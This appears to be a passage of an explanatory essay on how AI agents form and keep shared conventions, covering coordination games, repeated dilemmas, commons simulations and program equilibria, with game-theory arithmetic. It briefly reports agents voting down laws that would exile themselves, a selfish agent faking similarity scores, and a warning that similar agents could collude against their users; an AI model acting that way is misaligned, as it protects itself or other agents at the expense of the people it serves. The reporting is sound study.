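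A high match rate can hide this kind of division. Suppose 16 agents form two clusters of eight, one using C and the other D, in a network with 24 links, only two of which connect the clusters. If every link is used equally often, 22 of every 24 encounters, or 92%, end in a match. An operator who monitored only failed encounters might conclude that the agents had nearly agreed, even though they were evenly split.

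A long memory probably speeds up agreement in clustered networks, where an agent keeps meeting the same few neighbours and a long record of their choices helps it commit to the local letter. It probably slows agreement in spread-out networks because the record also holds many outdated choices from agents that have since switched. Agents that link different parts of a network matched less often than other agents on all eight networks, since their neighbours favoured different letters. The gap was larger with a memory of five or ten encounters than with two.

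Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how the agents choose. An agent might pick whatever its partners have played most often in the encounters it remembers, or whatever has earned it the most points. The first explanation fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. If that holds more widely, showing agents what others do may lead them to a common choice more effectively than increasing the reward for matching.

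To test whether the results depended on Gemini, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of its decisions to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95.4% of them and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. Despite this close agreement, a group using another model may still reach a different outcome, since Llama 3.1's shift towards M began with differences of only a few percentage points in most of its early decisions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that a full check would require rerunning the whole simulation with each model.

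If both studies are right, designers who want one convention across a whole system face a trade-off. Short memories help a group agree, but they probably also make it easier for a few dissenters to change the convention.

### Agents that have never met

Two delivery robots from different firms may have to get past each other the first time they meet. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, where independently developed agents have to work together without any earlier contact. Developers often test an agent in self-play, which pairs it with a copy of itself. Zero-shot coordination calls for cross-play, which pairs it with independently built agents. An agent can do very well in self-play by using a private code that no other firm's agent shares.

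Hayler and colleagues studied the difference with a small game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, pay to remove the wall, or quit. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. The two share every gain and loss, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

| What Alice and Bob do | Joint score |
|---|---|
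| Alice removes the wall (−5) and Bob names the animal he sees (+10) | 5 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses right | 10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses wrong | −10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice quits | 1 |

Two codes would work equally well: "light on means cat" and "light on means dog". If Alice and Bob share a code, they can score 10 every time. Let p be the probability that they do. If Bob always guesses, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, so it beats removing the wall only when

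10p − 10(1 − p) > 5, that is, p > 0.75.

Strangers have no reason to expect one code rather than the other, so p is one half and signalling is worth 0 on average, which is less than Alice would get by quitting. Bob gets 0.5 for declining, and guessing from the light is worth more than that only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the code. The best plan for two strangers is therefore for Alice to remove the wall, and for Bob to decline if she signals instead.

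Hayler and colleagues tested models mostly from late 2025. Some served as "text agents", which choose each move on their turn, and others as "code agents", which write a program for both roles in advance. Text agents running on different models scored well below 5 on average.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that nothing favoured one code over the other, but chose "light on means cat" because that seemed the usual way to pair the options. GPT-5.2 assumed the opposite code, "light on means dog", which it called the natural convention, and guessed accordingly without considering whether to decline.

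Some agents did not even use a consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues asked each agent for the same move 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn anything from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They usually removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only the light.

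Telling an agent that its partner was a copy of itself did not help, although two copies can score 10 by relying on a code that their model consistently favors. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall about half the time, down from more than 95%. They also guessed more often as Bob. The agents behaved as though they shared a code with their copies, but they did not have one.

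This could be because the agents reason poorly about what a partner will believe, or because they fail to notice that no convention exists. Hayler and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the wording also changed the agents' behavior, even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of one light that was on or off. Qwen3-14B quit more often when the instructions were in German. The code agents often relied on order. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off" alphabetically, so "on" means cat. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" comes first and means cat. Even agents that agree to use alphabetical order could choose opposite meanings if they read the instructions in different languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

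Meaning can help agents coordinate when it clearly favors one choice. In a game where one player shows a card to hint at another card, text agents did about as well as people, since both tended to show a card that resembled the target. Meaning makes coordination harder when it competes with another good reason for choosing. In a lever game, one lever had the highest payoff (1.01) and another had a big red arrow. Either would have been fine if every agent had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

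Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of nine games even when each played with a copy of itself. The two exceptions were the narrow tunnel, which resembles the hospital corridor, and a game with several identical levers. Grok's copies got through the tunnel in every run, and GPT-5.2's did in 98% of runs. In both games, the agents get more than one turn to recover from a clash.

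### A shared definition of good coordination

Developers cannot write a rule for every situation in which their agents might meet, but they could agree on general advice about how to act when no rule exists. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every developer would give to its agents. They tested it mainly by adding it to the agents' instructions.

In their handwritten version, an agent checks each action before choosing it, to avoid relying on an arbitrary convention. The agent should choose something else if a different signalling code could do the same job equally well, or if the two players could swap roles without making any difference. According to the text, most actions depend on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

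In Cat and Dog, the first question rules out the light, because "on means dog" would work as well as "on means cat". It does not rule out removing the wall. Hayler and colleagues had Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 play in every combination, including with copies of themselves, for five games each. Without the definition, the average score was 3.3. With it, every game scored 5. When they replaced the definition with worked examples of good coordination from three other games, the average was 4.3 and some pairs still had negative scores.

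The definition is unusually easy to adopt in Cat and Dog. If Alice removes the wall, it hardly matters which firm built Bob, since any competent partner can name an animal it can see. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice without the definition, scored 5 with all four partners. A developer could therefore benefit from adopting the definition before its rivals do. This would not be true in cases where both agents have to change their behavior for the plan to work.

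The wider results are more mixed. In self-play, the definition reduced text agents' failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The table shows figures for four of the games before and after the definition. In Tiny Hanabi, a card game, players use their moves to signal which cards they hold and can score up to 10 points. In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.

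| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | Grok 4.1 Fast: average score | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.8 → 5.0 | 9% → 0% | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.4 → 8.2 | 10% → 18% | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| Ten-round signalling | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −150 → −16 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |

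The main drawback of giving agents the definition appears in the ten-round game. It works like Cat and Dog, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light, but the same pair plays ten times. Without the definition, the agents usually worked out a code and earned far more than the safe 5 a round. With it, they took the safe option in every round. This still counts as a success in the failure rates, because Hayler and colleagues set the threshold for failure just below 50, the score for playing safe throughout. A harder version with scrambled signals had much the same result. So two of Grok's six improvements, and two of GPT-5.2's five, came with a large drop in the score.

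An agent that expects to meet its partner again can benefit from experimenting. Suppose Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses what she means. He is right half the time, so they score 0 on average in that round. Whether or not he is right, Bob learns Alice's code from the outcome, and if she sticks to it they can score 10 in each of the other nine rounds. Their average total is then 90, compared with 50 for playing safe.

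Hayler and colleagues argue that agents that form too few conventions are better than agents that rely on arbitrary ones and fail badly. That is reasonable when a failure is serious and there is no second chance. It is less persuasive for two agents that will share a warehouse for a year. Hayler and colleagues say that achieving both robustness and useful conventions is an unsolved problem.

Brittle Bridge poses a different problem because one agent has to go first and either could do it. The definition discourages roles that the players could swap, so sometimes both agents waited. Grok's average score still rose, because the penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse and one point for each turn spent waiting. The same problem would arise with the corridor rule. "Northbound backs out" is no better than "southbound backs out", so a robot that took the definition literally would not assume either.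 Once the hospital has published one of these rules, the robot no longer has to assume anything. The definition is therefore better suited to situations without a published rule, and it would need to make clear that agents should follow a published rule where one exists.

#### Agents that write code

The definition helped code agents less. In Cat and Dog, it raised the average score between programs by different models from −0.5 to 4.5. But it narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only one other game, the one with the red arrow. In the ten-round game, programs without the definition scored 96 in self-play and 25 in cross-play. The definition raised the cross-play score to 36, still below the 50 they could have had by playing safe. Hayler and colleagues found that the agents changed their programs in response to the definition but seldom dealt with unusual cases.

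Using the same model does not guarantee coordination either. Claude Opus 4.5's programs for Cat and Dog averaged 9.2 in self-play, but −7.5 when Hayler and colleagues paired programs it had written on separate occasions. The second average comes from only three pairings, so its exact value is unreliable. Still, two customers who ask the same model to write their robots' software could receive incompatible programs.

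#### A shorter version, found by machine

Hayler and colleagues also ran an automated search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a set of candidate texts, and Grok 4.1 Fast used each text to revise programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The search kept a new text if it made independently written programs work together better. After 20 steps, the search produced a definition about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. Under this definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations their partner might plausibly have, and avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason.

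The shorter definition worked better than the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, though the search had used only code agents. It also brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together, but none when Hayler and colleagues paired separate programs written by the same model. Neither definition improved text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi, a more demanding card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give one another hints about them.

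This kind of advice would not help the six developers much, because in an assurance game it favours the safe choice, which here is releasing the model.

#### Newer models and more reasoning

More capable models do not clearly coordinate better. Hayler and colleagues asked three newer models to play Alice in Cat and Dog and varied how much reasoning each did before answering. The table shows how often they removed the wall.

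| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Extra reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and Grok 4.5 somewhat, but GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed. Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which removed it about 75% of the time.

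More reasoning sometimes lowered the scores of smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because its reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner shared its code. With the handwritten definition, it scored between 4.5 and 4.9 at every effort level. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend without the definition and scored exactly 5 at every level with it.

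## Do agents keep a common rule when breaking it pays?

A robot that breaks the corridor rule only gets itself stuck, but a party that breaks the rule in a prisoner's dilemma gains by doing so. With the payoffs from the first section, a party gets 5 for breaking the rule alone, 3 if both keep it, 1 if neither does and 0 for keeping it alone. Two parties have no selfish reason to keep such a rule if they will never meet again, but they may have one if they expect to, because each can make its next move depend on what the other just did.

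### Tit-for-tat

The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at the first meeting and then doing whatever the other party did last time. It is itself a simple shared rule, since it fits in one sentence and each party applies it to what it has seen the other do.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. Tit-for-tat was the shortest of the 14 entries, and it won. After Axelrod published the results, tit-for-tat also won a second tournament with 62 entries, whose authors knew it had won the first.

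Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any single match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It won on total points by earning 3 a round with most partners, while the more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores. The outcome depended on which programs entered. A more forgiving program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone entered it in the second tournament, where other programs exploited its forgiveness and it came 24th.

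### How much the future has to count

Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It can stand for the chance that there will be a next round, for impatience, or for both. Suppose that both players follow a harsher rule than tit-for-tat, known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect forever. A player who keeps this rule gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it now gets 5, then 1 in every later round. Keeping the rule is at least as good when

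3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent that breaks the rule gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before it, all the later rounds together count as much as this one, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

Tit-for-tat requires more patient players, because its punishment can end after one round. A player who defects once and then cooperates through the retaliation gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The player gains from this if δ is below 2/3.

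Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that the end of the game also has to be uncertain. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Defecting in round nine then brings no later penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even with a long and uncertain future, both players may always defect, since neither gains by cooperating alone. With δ at 0.8, two players who follow grim trigger earn 15 each over the whole game, and two who always defect earn 5 each. If one follows the rule and the other always defects, the follower earns 4 and the defector earns 9. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game that requires little trust, because following the rule is the better choice for any player who thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will follow it too.

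Developers may not meet the condition on δ. If a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that this release will settle the race for good, it can give the next round a weight of at most 0.4, so even permanent retaliation would not deter it from breaking the rule.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection while the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and that may leave both defecting.

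Let e be the small probability that a player does the opposite of what it intended, and c the share of rounds in which each cooperates in the long run. A player cooperates either because its partner cooperated last time and it made no mistake, or because its partner defected and it did make one. So

c = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e, which gives c = 1/2.

In the long run the players average 2.25 a round, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin. The size of e does not change this average, and rarer mistakes only delay the decline to it.

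The remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Under generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. If g is too high, others can exploit it. Two kinds of exploitation set the limit. A partner that defects once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g, so 3(1 − g) has to be at least 2. A partner that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g), which must not exceed 3. Writing T, R, P and S for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most a player can safely forgive is

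g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, forgiving a third of defections raises cooperation from 50% to about 97%. A third is the most a player can safely forgive if the next round counts as much as this one. If the next round counts only 0.8 as much, the limit falls to one-sixth.

Developers would face the same problem if they retaliated on bad information, such as a false report that a rival had skipped a test. The damage is hard to repair. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, neither people nor language models readily restored trust after a betrayal.

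### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four dilemmas and told each to maximize its own points. When the agents played only once, all the recent models defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

With an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, groups of mixed models recovered on average 59% of the payoff difference between everyone defecting and everyone cooperating. Varying that chance between 70% and 90% made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Theory also predicts no change over this range, because the threshold with that experiment's payoffs is again one half, so the result is not evidence that the models are indifferent to the future.

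Tewolde and colleagues then gave each agent a new partner every round and showed it that partner's record. The agents recovered only 32% of the difference, and 23% when they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record, so a good reputation did not help an agent.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. This competition raised the gains from cooperation to 99% of the maximum when models played the same partner repeatedly, but without repetition it eliminated the few models that cooperated. Cooperation may also depend on whether agents choose each move or write a complete strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had recent models write strategies in advance and found a bias towards cooperation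 in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

### Shared resources

Reciprocity works well between two parties because withdrawing cooperation hurts only the one that defected. If one of six developers releases early and the other five retaliate by releasing too, they also punish one another, so a group needs penalties that fall only on the offender.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities get their members to keep common rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations without a private owner or a government manager. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting the cows. A local official fined those who sent too many, and he had an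 incentive to catch them because he kept half of the fine.

Ostrom found that lasting systems tended to share certain features. They had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that fitted local conditions, and a way for users to change those rules. The monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Users could settle disputes cheaply, and outside governments respected their right to organize. Large systems were made up of smaller ones. Sanctions were graduated, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences.

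A small first penalty, like forgiveness in tit-for-tat, allows for the chance that the offender may have made a mistake or faced an emergency. It also shows everyone else that someone is checking for violations, which reassures those who will keep the rule as long as others do. But an agent that exists for one task lacks the long-term stake of Ostrom's villagers, who lived side by side and expected their children to inherit the same pasture.

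#### Fishing and grazing

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents running on the same model shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, then saw what everyone had caught and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one took 20 while the rest took 10, the 40 tons left would grow back to only 80. That agent would keep all of the extra catch, but all five would have fewer fish to draw on. If they kept taking the same amounts, the fish would run out in the third month.

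Two other versions applied the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Each model had 15 runs of up to twelve months. GPT-4o, the best model, sustained the resource to the end in 53.3% of its runs, and Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did so. These models are now far out of date, but newer experiments have built on this one.

Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish their habits for three simulated months, then added a fifth whose only goal was its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average time before collapse fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. The simulation had no fines, so the other agents could only try to persuade the newcomer to take smaller catches. They succeeded in one run that went well.

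Piatti and colleagues found that the resource lasted four months longer on average when they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. However, the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to work out. *Theory of Scene* reused the simulation without this sentence because it gives agents reasoning they did not produce themselves. The gain therefore supports publishing a numerical limit at least as much as teaching agents to ask "what if everyone did this?" Piatti and colleagues also found that models choosing without a group to talk to picked a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time.

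#### Voting on a policy

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of ten agents fish a shared lake without a payoff table, which users of a real commons don't have either. Each agent had a one-sentence personal strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations or taking as much as possible before others did. In each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could fine one another, revised their strategies and voted on a shared policy. The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds, and counted a run as over when the fish ran out or an agent starved.

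When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted close to 50 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups about 30. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 agents cut their agreed effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds, while GPT-4o agents took about 30 rounds to reach 0.6. When fish grew back slowly, the larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic strategies, but smaller models failed early whichever strategies they started with. When fish were plentiful, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that an agent starved.

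Gupta and colleagues started some groups in which all or half of the agents were selfish, but they did not add a selfish newcomer to an established group. In further runs with three models, they removed either the vote or the information about others' success that let agents copy high earners.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote on a shared policy only | 27.1 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
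| Neither | 16.2 |

Groups that started selfish and had only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds. Copying successful neighbours probably hurts such groups because the agent that does best in the short run is often the one that overfishes. The vote helped GPT-4o less, and its groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone.

#### Laws with penalties

Newer models have been tested in a setting where they can write enforceable rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let five agents propose laws as short programs, which took effect automatically if a majority approved. The laws could cap catches, fine agents, redistribute fish or exile a member. The study covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, with 40 runs in each condition. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.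 Exile did not count as starvation.

| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They did not clearly help under scarcity, when a group most needs rules. The agents wrote laws that would have reduced demand but voted them down. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch caps but only 1.6% of exile laws whose preview named the agent to be exiled. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85% of its own exile laws when the preview named another agent, but only 3% when the preview named Qwen's own agent.

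In a separate test, Rehm put different versions of one exile law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Exile is far from a graduated sanction, but the result suggests that groups should agree on penalties before anyone knows who will face them.

#### Scarcity and unreliable partners

Agents that had no laws also overused a shared resource when it was scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 draw on a shared energy reserve. Each copy had to keep its own electricity running and could not talk to the others or see how much they took. All three models preserved the reserve while demand stayed within what it could renew. When demand was 20% higher, they drew it below its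 most productive level within five to seven rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given each later round 95% of the weight of the one before. The agents acted as if they gave later rounds much less weight than that. A long future therefore doesn't lead agents to show restraint unless they give it weight when they choose.

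*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on a partner that stops cooperating, though it uses a different game. Six agents started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a disaster might wipe out everything they had kept. An equal share of the target was 20 per agent, or 2 a round.

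Four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, paid about 20 at every level of risk above zero. At a 10% risk, they would have done better to pay nothing, which would have left them with 36 on average. Four models paid even when there was no risk. They seemed to follow "pay your share" as a habit. The original instructions said the group must reach the target, but most models still paid at zero risk when Huynh and colleagues made the instructions neutral, so this wording was not the main cause.

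The habit was easy to disrupt. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, and each agent nearly always contributed exactly 2 per round. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen agent with five Gemini agents, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Groups made up entirely of Qwen agents failed the same way, so Qwen was not shrewdly exploiting the others. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could absorb the same partner because they contributed slightly more than their share. A rule that needs every contribution can therefore fail because of one unreliable member, unless the others contribute a little extra.

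### Cooperating with a similar agent

AI agents may have a reason to cooperate that people seldom have: their partner may run on the same model and tend to make the same choices. An agent that decides to defect then has evidence that its partner will defect as well. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and let b be the probability that the partner would switch to defection if the agent did. Cooperating is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − b) + b. Cooperating is at least as good when

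3 ≥ 5 − 4b, so b ≥ 1/2.

This is the same inequality as for the repeated game, with the agents' similarity in place of future rounds. Many decision theorists reject the argument because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's, and the agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. The argument works only for the kind of player that Hammond considered as an exception to standard game theory.

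*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat similarity to the other player as a reason to cooperate. Nine models were given a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, with ten trials at each score. Without a score, all but GPT-4o defected in nearly every trial. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

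The agents were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored those scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. Among scores based on real answers, those from questions about moral choices recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, while those from a very hard academic exam recovered almost none.

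The main experiments had no selfish newcomer, but GPT-5.4 mini shows what one could do. An agent that defects whatever the score gets the highest payoff from any partner that trusts it, so a selfish agent would want to fake a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify. They also found that similarity helped much less with more than two players, and they note that similar agents might use their similarity to collude against their users.

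### From toy games to deployed agents

The percentages in these experiments are unlikely to hold for deployed agents, because they depend heavily on instructions, and a deployed agent's instructions come from a customer who wants a task done. In one of Rehm's tests, one sentence of framing raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. When Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped paying at zero risk but still paid its full share at 10% risk.

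Asking an agent what it would do is not a good substitute for watching it. Several of the models Huynh and colleagues tested correctly said which strategy earned more at each level of risk, then paid in the same amount whatever the risk. Familiar games may also make models look better than they are. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it appears so often in their training data.

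Most of the 2026 experiments used small, inexpensive models. Their results are weak evidence about the most capable systems, but reasonable evidence about agents that firms run in large numbers, which are likely to be cheap. Tests with copies of one model are a worse guide, as the failures of Gemini groups with one Qwen member showed.

The conditions for cooperation carry over better because they depend on the payoffs rather than on a model's habits. Retaliation works only if agents can recognize a partner that cheated them. Agents in most of the repeated games could see what each of the others had done, but the users of the energy reserve could not. A deployed agent that cheats may also be able to return under a new name, so that its partners don't recognize it. Firms whose agents share a server could deal with this by tying each agent to a lasting identity and logging what it uses. They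 could publish a numerical limit slightly below the server's capacity, so that one overuser does not bring it down. The server could then slow down offenders a little at first and more if they persist. Someone has to control the server for these measures to work, but the agents don't have to be cooperative by nature.

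## How can an agent make its promise to follow a rule believable?

Logs and lasting identities help when agents will meet again, but some agents will meet only once. Suppose agents from two firms share a server for one afternoon. They face the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before: 5 for exceeding the limit alone, 3 if both keep to it, 1 if neither does, and 0 for keeping to it alone. Before they start, each sends the other a message promising to keep to its limit. The messages don't change the payoffs, so each agent still does better by exceeding its limit. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

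People often keep promises to protect their reputations. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents may lack a stable reputation because their operators can start and stop them at will. An operator can also give an agent that cheated a new name, edit an agent's instructions after it has made a promise, or run several copies of an agent when only one of them made the promise. So even good evidence about an agent's character is little help in predicting what its operator will do next.

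### What a commitment device must do

A commitment device is anything that makes breaking a promise impossible, visible or damaging to whoever breaks it. It has to bind the agent to the right thing, and the other party has to see that it binds.

An agent will keep to its limit if exceeding it means forfeiting a deposit of more than 2, or facing any other penalty of that size. But the deposit can't affect what the other agent does unless that agent knows about it.

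Choosing what to commit to is harder, and the right choice depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs a conditional commitment, which binds it only if the other agent is bound too. If it instead made itself unable to exceed its limit no matter what, and proved this to the other agent, the other would get 5 by exceeding its own limit and only 3 by keeping to it. The other would therefore cheat, and the first agent would get 0. In an assurance game, an unconditional commitment is enough. Once one of two developers can no longer release its model, the other gets 3 by holding its model back and 2 by releasing it, so it holds back.

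Conditional commitments can leave the outcome undecided. If two agents each say "I will keep to my limit if you keep to yours", both could keep to their limits or both could exceed them without breaking their word, so something else has to determine which they do.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied this problem using open-source games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code, then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the simplest example to 1984. That program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs.

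Suppose the other firm has submitted this copy-only program. The table shows what you would get from four possible replies.

| Your program | What the copy-only program does | Your payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 3 |
| The same program with one character changed | Defects | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects | 1 |
| Always cooperate | Defects | 0 |

You cannot get 5, because your program would have to defect while the copy-only program cooperates, and the copy-only program cooperates only with a program that would cooperate in return. Your best reply is to submit the same program. The same is true for the other firm, so cooperation is stable even though the agents meet only once and no one imposes a fine.

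The second row shows how fragile this is. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment, which doesn't change what a program does, is enough to end cooperation. If one firm's file has an extra space at the end of a line, the two programs still follow the same rule, but each finds that the other is not an exact copy, so both defect. The firms therefore have to agree on the exact text, and if either fixes a bug, both have to update together.

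#### Proving that the other will cooperate

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with a program that will defect, so nobody can exploit it.

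When two such programs meet, they cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for the other's proof. Anyone reading the code can see that if the claim "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a proof system that can establish "if this claim has a proof, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Oesterheld notes that this still works when the programs look only at proofs up to some length, such as a million characters, which they must do in order to finish.

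#### Simulating the other

A program can also find out what the other will do by running it. If both programs did only this, they would run each other forever. To prevent this, there is a small probability ε that a program simply cooperates without running the other. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result.

If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations lasts 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector's average payoff is 1.2.

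A subtler rival might defect only occasionally, with a small probability x. It gains 2 when it does. But a simulation of the rival also defects with probability x, and the fair program copies the simulation unless it has cooperated outright. The rival therefore loses 3 with probability (1 − ε)x. Defecting does not pay if

3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, so ε ≤ 1/3.

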